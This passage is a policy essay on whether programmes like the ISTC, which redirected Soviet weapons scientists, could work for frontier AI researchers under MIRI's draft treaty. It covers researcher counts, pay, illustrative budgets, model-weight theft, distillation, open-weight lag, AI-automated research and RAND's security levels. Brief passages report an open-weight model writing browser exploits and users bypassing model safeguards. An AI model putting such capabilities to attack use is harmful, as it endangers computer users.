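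The trend is only an average, and by the same estimate the transformer, the design behind current language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself. Inspectors who count chips can do nothing about an invention like that, so the treaty works only if the people who might invent the next one stop looking for it. This is a new form of the necessity premise, in which somebody needs the researcher to get round the limit on chips, much as a missile programme needed the guidance engineer to build its missile.

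Article VIII would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop;
- ways of spreading training over many sites, outside the monitored facilities;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would class each activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled activities and would have to prevent banned ones. They also could not fund, host, publish or teach banned research. The ban on teaching would fill a gap in the post-Soviet programmes, which did little about technical universities. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. A redirection programme would presumably move people into such work.

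How many people would need other work depends heavily on how the restriction is worded. *Article VIII* on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book from the same institute, is broader than the version by Scher and colleagues. It would restrict all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that made AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. An engineer who found a way to make future chatbots cheaper to run might need permission under *Article VIII*, but probably not under the other version.

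### The ISTC as a precedent

Article IX deals with enforcement. Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers working close to the restricted areas and punishes those who break the rules. To reassure other countries, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and monitor the employment status of people who used to do restricted work.

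Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for that last measure, but the comparison is poor. The ISTC funded and inspected projects. Its auditors had no right to track a physicist who moved to another job, and nobody used it as a register of Soviet weapons scientists. *Article IX* on the website If Anyone Builds It proposes monitoring researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs, which is even further from what the ISTC did.

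Scher (2025) offers a closer model for this kind of monitoring in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave three months before the draft appeared. He pointed out that the US government works hard to stop its soldiers and intelligence staff from defecting, and suggested applying some of the same methods to AI researchers. But someone who joined a private company to improve a chatbot never agreed to the supervision that intelligence officers accept as a condition of the job, and might not be American.

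Scher and colleagues also cite the ISTC to show that incentives can complement penalties, and it is a better precedent for this point. They expect the treaty to put some researchers out of work, much as the Soviet collapse did. The ISTC shows that governments can support people in this position with civilian projects, and the studies by Ball and Gerber and by Ganguli give some evidence that the money affects what recipients do. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also describes the centre as a peaceful alternative for Soviet nuclear researchers. However, Article IX contains only monitoring and penalties. The commentary mentions the incentive but gives no budget, list of eligible people or organisation to run it.

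The commentary also cites Project Overcast, another name for Operation Paperclip, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. But the United States paid the German engineers in that programme to keep building rockets, which is much easier than paying people to leave their field.

Combining grants with penalties creates a problem the ISTC did not have. A Russian physicist who applied for a project took little risk, since the Russian government had to approve it. Under Article IX, researchers who applied for a grant would be showing a government that they had the skills it wanted to monitor. People who had already broken the rules, or were thinking of it, would have good reason not to apply. Governments could keep the fund separate from the enforcement agency, but the agency would still want the fund's list of names.

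### How many researchers there are

The draft's case for monitoring researchers depends on their being few enough to watch. Scher and colleagues give several counts, which differ mainly in whom they include.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People one executive would trust to develop a frontier model | Under 150 | His own judgement, in an interview |
| Researchers critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common opinion, with the same interview as support |
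| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, with an allowance for other companies |
| People attending the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate of attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Total staff of ten companies and an allowance for Google's chip division |

The estimate of about 5,000 technical staff starts with the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 (470), Google's Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Meta's Llama 3 (559) and three Chinese models (544 together), a total of 2,708. The rest is an allowance for Anthropic, xAI and others that do not publish such lists. The method is reasonable for a rough figure, though this allowance makes up nearly half of the estimate. The lists also date from different years, so a researcher who moved from Google to OpenAI could appear twice, and someone who joined after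 a list came out would not appear.

The estimates changed quickly while MIRI was working on the draft. In his August 2025 talk, Scher put the technical staff at one or two thousand and thought the total would be perhaps 100,000 with hardware companies and others included. By November the figures were 5,000 and a million. The companies have grown since then, so any list of names would need constant revision.

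The figure "sub-150" comes from David Luan, who ran Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence. He was estimating how many researchers he would put in charge of a very expensive supply of compute for building such a model. An investor needs that much confidence in a researcher before risking so much money on a training run, but a government with money to waste could settle for someone less proven. The number of people who could build the model on a second or third attempt must be well above 150.

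Frazier uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how a small number of people can matter. About 200 researchers led its work, and around a quarter of them had spent time at American universities. He suggests that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring those fifty and impeding their return to China, though he does not recommend it. This might have worked, but the other 150 would still have been in China, and nobody knows which of the 200 the company could not have replaced.

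In some respects, AI researchers would be easier to reach than Russian weapons scientists were. They sign papers, list their employers online and work for well-known companies, whereas Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let Ball and Gerber survey its scientists. People outside the large companies would still be difficult to reach. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a big secret project, but accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention. In his talk, Scher called verifying a research ban a "question mark". He also said that tracking people would work only as long as humans, rather than AI systems, did most of the research.

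### Competing with the companies' pay

A weapons designer at Chelyabinsk-70 earned less than $15 a month in early 1992, so a modest grant could greatly improve a family's life. Such a grant would make little difference to AI researchers, who are highly paid. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026).

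Some companies have offered far more to people they especially wanted. The New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a young researcher, $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) also covers a reported offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that figure, and Tulloch had not accepted the offer at the time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) cites a Wired report that Meta's best packages reached $300 million over four years. A Meta spokesman called such reports false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The largest numbers are therefore uncertain and apply to very few people. The average at OpenAI is a better guide to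 the pay a redirection fund would have to compete with, although a few very large awards could raise it above what a typical employee receives.

Meta's offers of $100 million also give some evidence on whether money changes what AI researchers do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, boasted that nobody of significance had accepted them. Within days several people left, according to Fortune (2025), and the company's research chief wrote an anguished memo to the staff. So money can persuade some researchers to change jobs, but not others. Those who left, however, went to a rival to do much the same work with plenty of chips. A redirection fund would require them to give up that work, probably for less money.

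Some might accept anyway. An OpenAI employee whose shares have made them rich can afford to leave a job that worries them. But a salary would also attract them less, so the fund would have to offer something else, such as an interesting problem and the means to work on it. Avrorin made this point about his own scientists when he rejected the idea of a pension. AI researchers usually need a great deal of compute, which could cost the fund more than their salaries.

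### An illustrative budget

The budgets below use invented salaries and leave out compute, offices and administration. They show only the scale of the expense.

| People paid | Pay per person per year | Cost per year | Multiple of Nunn-Lugar's first $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $1 million | $5 billion | 12.5 |
| 300 | $10 million | $3 billion | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | $300,000 | $300 million | 0.75 |

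Adjusting for inflation since 1992 would reduce these multiples by somewhat more than half. But most of the $400 million was for weapons rather than scientists, and the first American payment towards the ISTC was only $25 million. By 1998 the centre was spending about $3,300 a year on each participant. Even after inflation, a researcher paid $1 million would cost well over a hundred times as much.

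Rich governments could still afford $5 billion. OpenAI alone awarded about $6 billion in stock in 2025, on Fortune's figures (4,000 × $1.5 million). But the money might achieve little if AI development remained legal, because the companies have enough money and applicants to replace most of the researchers who left. If the fund hired 100 of the 300 most important people, the other 200 would become more valuable and their employers would train successors faster. The fund might slow development for a while, but it would be bidding against companies that earn money from the work it was meant to stop.

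In the third row of the table, an international ban is already in force. Companies could no longer legally employ anyone on the banned research, so pay for those skills would fall. If 4,000 of the 5,000 researchers found permitted work on their own, a fund that supported the other 1,000 at $300,000 each would cost less than Nunn-Lugar's first year. The situation would also be much closer to the one the ISTC faced, in which skilled people had lost their work through a political decision.

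Even then, the fund could not outbid a government determined to break the ban. Paying five researchers Deitke's reported average of about $62 million a year would cost roughly $310 million, slightly more than the fund's whole salary budget. Like the ISTC, the fund would have to rely on most people turning such offers down, though Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to obey the law.

### Practices that already resemble redirection

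Charities that fund AI safety give grants to people who want to move into the field, typically to cover living costs while they study or carry out a first project. Like the ISTC's grants, these are voluntary and pay for specific work at a modest rate, but their purpose is different: to add safety researchers. A grant that brings in a student who was never going to join an AI company counts as a success, though it takes nobody away from dangerous work. The grants could prevent some dangerous research if they went to experienced staff at the leading developers, but those staff would take the largest pay cut by accepting one.

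Some employers put departing staff on garden leave, paying them to stay at home during their notice period. The company already knows who these people are and what they know, so it has no trouble reaching the right ones. Garden leave delays an employee's move to a competitor but doesn't prevent it. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, six months at home would leave a researcher's knowledge of training methods behind by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3). A government could pay for longer leave, but most researchers would probably find years of idleness as unappealing as Avrorin expected his physicists to.

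Non-compete clauses forbid employees to join a rival for a set time after they leave, sometimes without pay. They are closer to the Soviet travel bans than to the ISTC, because they restrict where researchers can go and do not fund them to do other work. California, where several of the leading developers are based, refuses to enforce nearly all of them. Where they do apply, they protect one company's secrets from another, but employees can still do the same research for their current employer.

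After Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, Frazier proposed protecting AI experts from foreign attack. His options include a voluntary scheme modelled on witness protection, with guards and perhaps a move to a safer city, and subsidies for companies that improve their own security. The most modest is a channel for companies to tell the FBI about planned trips abroad and suspicious messages. He puts the cost of witness protection at a little over $80,000 per person per year. Covering 5,000 people at that rate would cost slightly more than $400 million a year, about the same as the original Nunn-Lugar ceiling.

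Protection would not change what anyone works on, but the channel to the FBI could help a later redirection programme, because a government would learn from it who the important researchers are and who is trying to recruit them. Frazier is also aware of the danger of giving a state this information. He cites Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist. The government began keeping a file on Vavilov in 1929 and arrested him in 1940.

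Ordinary hiring already redirects many AI researchers, but towards the companies that a redirection programme would draw them away from. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that the companies' pay is drawing experts out of universities. Universities are the obvious place for researchers who leave frontier development, but they are now struggling to keep the researchers they have.

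### "Pacing the Frontier"

No one has surveyed AI researchers about how they would respond to an offer, as Ball and Gerber did with Russian scientists. The nearest thing is an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They warned that AI systems might soon take over AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development.

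The open letter had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to the newsletter thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the programmer Simon Willison afterwards gave a total of 1,324. The signers included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher whose job is to find big improvements in training, wrote that he used to wish they were easier to find, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". His comment is at least a hint that some of the people a redirection programme would want to reach have doubts about their own work.

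The signers were still a small minority of the companies' employees. One observer whom thezvi quotes used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. But even if all 1,224 signers had been researchers, they would have made up only about a quarter of the 5,000 in MIRI's count, which was already out of date.

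The letter was also easy to sign, since the signers did not offer to leave their jobs, take less money or let an inspector interview them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of slowing down later. Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, thought the letter played down the danger.

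On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Some may have disliked publicity. But people who would not put their names to a request their employers supported may also be slow to register with an agency that can punish them, which matters for any programme that depends on knowing who people are.

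The letter is more useful as evidence about whether companies would consent to losing researchers. Its signers complained that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found industry leaders converging on the same view. A company under that pressure would not willingly let an outside fund hire away its best researchers, since its competitors would benefit. It might agree if every competitor lost researchers at the same time. The Russian institutes had far less to lose from the ISTC, which brought them money and usually left the scientists on their staff.

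### Objections to paying researchers

A fund that pays people for having done dangerous research gives others a reason to start. If former frontier researchers could expect $300,000 a year for pleasant civilian work, a few years at an AI company would become an even better career move. Something like this happened in Russia, where officials at some institutes told GAO that American money helped them attract younger staff. The usual remedy is a cut-off date, so that the fund supports only people who did restricted research before governments announced the programme. Published contributor lists would make an AI researcher's history easier to check than a Russian scientist's weapons background. However, people who learned the skills after the cut-off date would be just as dangerous, and the fund could not support them.

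Part-time work would be a more serious problem for an AI fund than it was for the ISTC. The United States could tolerate a designer who spent three days a week on Russian warheads, because its aim was to keep him from working for Iran. The MIRI draft is meant to stop the research everywhere, including in the researcher's own country. Someone who spent four days a week on medical imaging and the fifth on banned training methods would defeat that purpose. Monitoring large clusters of chips would limit the experiments this person could run, but they could still develop ideas and try them on a few chips at home. A fund could insist on full-time contracts but, like the ISTC, it would not know what its grantees did outside working hours.

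It may also be hard to tell permitted from restricted research. Suppose a redirected researcher finds a way to train a drug-discovery model with a tenth of the data. This would be a success for the programme if the method worked only on molecules, but if it also worked on language, the fund would have paid for the kind of advance that Article VIII would ban. The researcher may not know whether it does until the experiment is over. Scher and colleagues would leave such decisions to a Research Controls division, which could change the boundaries as the science developed, and they want secure procedures for reporting accidental discoveries. The ISTC's funders reviewed every proposal for possible military uses before paying for it, and a fund for AI researchers could do the same. The reviewers would need to understand the research as well as the applicants did, so they would probably come from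 the same small group of people.

Many scientists would object to any state deciding what they may investigate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. Its constitutionality remains unresolved, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked. Redirection has an advantage over a ban here, because a grant restricts nobody who turns it down and governments already decide which research to pay for. In 2014, for example, the United States paused its funding of certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, without making them illegal. But governments have much less influence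 over AI through funding, because private companies pay for most of the leading research. Without a ban, researchers who refused the grant could continue their existing work.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments may want their researchers to continue. Russia gave up very little by accepting the ISTC, since it kept its own arsenal. The MIRI draft would require the United States and China to halt research that both see as a source of wealth and military power. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would threaten whoever built it, so neither country would gain by winning the race. If leaders came to believe this, they would have good reason to consent, but Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough as of mid-2025. In his talk, Scher described how both might cheat by keeping back some chips and quietly recruiting their best scientists for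 a secret project, and grants would not reach those scientists.

A country could also withdraw its consent later, as Russia did. The MIRI draft would require twelve months' notice, twice as long as the ISTC did, and the other countries could use that year to try to ensure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. They might be able to remove or disable its chips, but its researchers would still be there with most of their skills, perhaps after several years of foreign grants.

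## What changes when expertise can be copied

Researchers who left a redirection programme would take their skills with them, but each could still work for only one employer at a time. Many people can use copies of a trained model at once. A stolen copy works as well as the original, whereas an Iranian student in St Petersburg probably learned only part of what his lecturer knew. A copy also remains usable after a human expert would have forgotten the work or retired, and anyone who has one can supply every other buyer at almost no cost. Redirection worked by giving people with scarce skills something else to do, and there seems to be no way to do the same with a copied model.

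This argument is mostly right about the file. But a file is less useful on its own than the argument assumes, and it loses some of its value as better models come out.

### A leak compared with a defection

Suppose a country has 100 weapons experts, each with a 1% chance of joining a foreign weapons programme in any year. It should expect to lose one a year. A redirection fund that halves that chance cuts the expected loss to one every two years. If the fund starts after three experts have left, it still halves the chance for the other 97.

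Suppose a company keeps a model's weights at ten sites, each with a 1% chance of theft in any year. The chance that all ten stay secure for a year is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance of a leak is about 9.6%. Over five years, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

| Yearly chance for each expert or site | Experts lost in five years, out of 100 | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
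|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 5 | 9.6% | 39% |
| 0.5% | About 2.5 | 4.9% | 22% |

Halving the risk of a leak is worth nearly as much for a model file as for people, provided nothing has leaked yet. After the first leak the thief has the whole model, so better security at the ten sites can protect only the next one.

The calculation assumes that thefts at different sites and in different years are independent. They probably aren't, since the sites would run much the same software and one employee might have access to several. If every theft used a shared flaw to hit all ten sites at once, the chance of a leak would be 1% a year instead of 9.6%. A 1% chance at each site gives a yearly total between 1% and 10%, however the thefts are related. But a shared flaw would be a good reason to think that 1% per site is too low.

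The example also exaggerates the difference between people and files, because it treats each defector as adding the same harm. If a state needed only one expert, most of the harm would come from the first defection. The chance that at least one of the 100 experts defects in a given year is 63%, and halving each person's risk reduces it only to 39%. Zinberg's warning about five scientists in Iran or Libya described a similar danger.

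A stolen model does not always become available to every buyer. A government that stole a rival's best model would have good reason to keep it secret, although others could then steal it from that government's data centres too. Other thieves want to share what they take. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum for anyone to download.

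### Running a copy

Many people can use copies of the same model weights at once, but a chip running one person's copy is unavailable to others. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A thief with the same weights and a hundredth of the chips could run about 300 agents.

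*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's report of November 2026, states that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A rival with stolen weights and 100 researchers who worked in the same way would need roughly $240,000 of computation a day, or about $88 million a year. It would presumably pay less if it ran its own chips, but the expense would still be serious for a small group, though not for a government or a large company.

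Some dangerous work needs far less compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The need for compute therefore limits someone who wants to run a research laboratory much more than someone who wants to break into computers.

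### How quickly a copy ages

A stolen model will work as well in ten years as on the day of the theft, but the developer it was stolen from will have trained better ones by then. The thief's advantage lasts roughly until someone publishes an open-weight model of the same quality, because anyone can then use that model without stealing it.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag in months depends a good deal on how one converts points into time.

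The lag also varies with the task. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models on cyberattack tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as an Anthropic model from February 2026, and about as well on long tasks as one from November 2025.

| Comparison | How far open-weight models trail | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
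| General capability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Cyber capability index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier models, so the lag is shrinking on its tests. But the gap has grown in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses ratings from people who compare two models' answers instead of a fixed test. The best closed model led the best open one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026.

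The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers cannot train for. Its data are limited, though, and some private testers may have run the open models through services that made them perform worse. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Companies also have better models than the ones they sell. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

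If the real lag is eight months, the chance of a theft in that time at the ten sites in the earlier example is about 6.5%. If open-weight developers keep up their pace, anyone will be able to download an equally good model for free at the end of those eight months. On these assumptions, preventing theft delays the spread of the capability by at most eight months, and publication spreads it far more than theft does. Scher and colleagues give a similar figure for companies. They think that if only the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

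How much those months matter depends on what the holder wants. A company competing with OpenAI gets little lasting benefit from last year's model. But someone who needs help with a particular attack can keep using any model good enough for it, even after much better ones appear. The necessary hardware also becomes easier to get. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. Nobody controls how published models are used, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

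The Soviet problem became smaller each year as the scientists grew old. A stock of published models only grows.

### Theft and imitation

There is much less public evidence of stolen model weights than of stolen documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while involved with technology companies in China. A redirection grant would hardly have tempted him, since he already had a well-paid civilian job. Stopping him from emigrating after he had copied the documents would not have recovered them.

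A competitor can also acquire some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by asking the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This method is known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with all three and supports limits on selling chips to China, so its account calls for some caution. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the three companies' models improved.

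Distillation produces an imitation that may be much worse than the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. These models copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters, but gained little ability on tasks that the answers did not cover. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, which give an imitator more to learn from, so distillation may work better now than it did in 2023.

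This weakens the claim that a copy is always as good as the original, but it doesn't help the owner much. A company can keep its model's weights at two sites instead of ten, but to earn money from the model it must let customers ask it questions.

### What the weights leave out

Someone who obtains a model's weights can run the model and adapt it with further training. The weights do not include the training data, the developer's methods, or the staff's knowledge of which experiments failed and why. A thief who wants to build the developer's next model therefore has to obtain these separately or work them out.

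Anthropic treats its methods as worth protecting in their own right. In autumn 2026 it let METR study how fast its research was accelerating, then removed much of the evidence from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who said the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said they were commercially sensitive, which alone may explain the removal. Either way, the company believes competitors would learn something valuable from the details.

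Researchers carry many of these methods in their heads, so redirecting researchers can help keep the methods from spreading. An experienced researcher from Anthropic who joined a laboratory with an open-weight model could help it build a better one, much as the guidance engineer could have helped a state that already had rockets. But some of that knowledge is as easy to copy as the weights. A trick that makes training cheaper may fit on one page, like the instruction to keep the wire short in Collins's laser. After one researcher has explained it to a new employer, a fund gains little by keeping others who know it from leaving. Judgement about which experiment to try next remains scarce, provided that AI systems cannot supply it.

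### How much of the research AI systems do

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Led" refers to AL4, at which the AI system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated at least AL3, at which AI does large portions of a task under close direction. None had reached AL5.

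Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that letting AI systems judge AI work is risky. The rise since February is too large to be only rating error, unless the way the work was rated changed, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

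Leading 26% of the work is also very different from replacing 26% of the researchers. If AI did that share of every project instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, projects would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Anthropic ran into a version of this limit when Claude wrote code so quickly that human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

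OpenAI claimed in September to have built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It worked under human direction, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The November report counts only tasks that agents finished by themselves. By that measure, their estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. In October, agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

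Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats the report's caveat that some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. According to the same article, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every important idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

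### Has AI research become faster?

If AI systems were replacing a large part of the research staff, models should be improving faster than before. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace. But two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, with access to internal data and to results from unreleased models.

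METR's statistical estimate was that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This is consistent with Anthropic's own estimate of at least 1.5, which thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says it gave when it released Opus 5.5 in September. The same article adds that, apart from one jump, the acceleration is hard to see in the public models and becomes clear only when the unreleased ones are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

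METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI and 2 times with it. Most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant, not from AI systems working alone.

All this is best treated as provisional. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautioned that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

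Staff estimates are much larger. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Even a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for chips or for a colleague's review.

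### The value of redirecting one researcher

At present, automation probably makes the best researchers more valuable to their employers. In October the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, but most of the important ideas still came from people. Someone who is good at choosing experiments can now direct far more work than a year earlier, so the company would lose more if a fund hired that person away.

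For researchers who mainly carry out other people's ideas, the effect is the opposite. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many researchers think their teams could lose several people and make up the work with agents, given enough compute.

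If ten people at a company choose the experiments and ninety carry them out, a fund that hired nine of the ninety might delay the company by a few weeks. Hiring five of the ten could set it back much further, at least until others learned to do their job. The programme would therefore need to find those five, who may not be the most senior people or those listed first on a paper. The ISTC could pay a whole team at Sarov and hope that it included the important designers, but an AI programme that did the same would mostly pay people whom the company could replace with agents.

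If AI systems become as good as the ten at choosing experiments, even hiring all ten would achieve little, because the company would then depend mainly on its weights and chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as computing equipment, instead of labour. This could give some warning of the change. As that share rises, a fund that pays people can influence less of the research.

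Nobody knows when this will happen. One researcher OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, while others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced slop. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but was not confident about that. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The ISTC started work just over two years after it was announced. At that pace, a fund that governments announced at the end of 2026 would open after OpenAI's target date.

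## Controls on AI systems that could take the place of redirection

A redirection grant that worked as its funders hoped kept a weapons scientist's expertise from dangerous buyers, put it to peaceful use and gave outsiders a view into a formerly secret institute. The scientist's weapons skills might also lapse during years of civilian work, although many grants worked against this by keeping design teams together. One contract could serve all these purposes because the expertise belonged to one person. With an AI system, whose expertise is stored in a file, each purpose needs a separate measure.

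### Protecting weights from theft

To keep a model from dangerous buyers, its developer first has to stop them from stealing it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, mainly from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew up five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should usually defeat. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional hackers who are not trying especially hard. SL3 should hold against criminal syndicates and a company's own disgruntled employees, and SL4 against most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies. SL5 should stop even those agencies' top-priority operations.

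RAND concentrated on the weights because they hold the results of all the expensive parts of training in one file. A thief who has them needs only some computing power and the model's architecture (the general plan of its calculations) to run the model, and the weights may reveal the architecture. The weights are also easier to guard than the architecture, which an engineer can memorise. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive access needs approval from more than one person.

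Large model files take a long time to steal if the owner limits how fast data can leave. RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes, and at SL4 it recommends hardware that enforces such a limit. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabit per second, a thief would need about 185 days to copy the whole file, which gives the owner plenty of time to notice. But a chatbot with millions of customers has to send out far more than a megabit per second, so a limit this strict would suit a research system better.

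Companies do not say publicly which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If this one estimate is right, most of them could not reliably stop a determined state, and some could not reliably stop a dishonest employee either. This is because SL2 does not cover insiders, such as Linwei Ding, who took thousands of pages from Google. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

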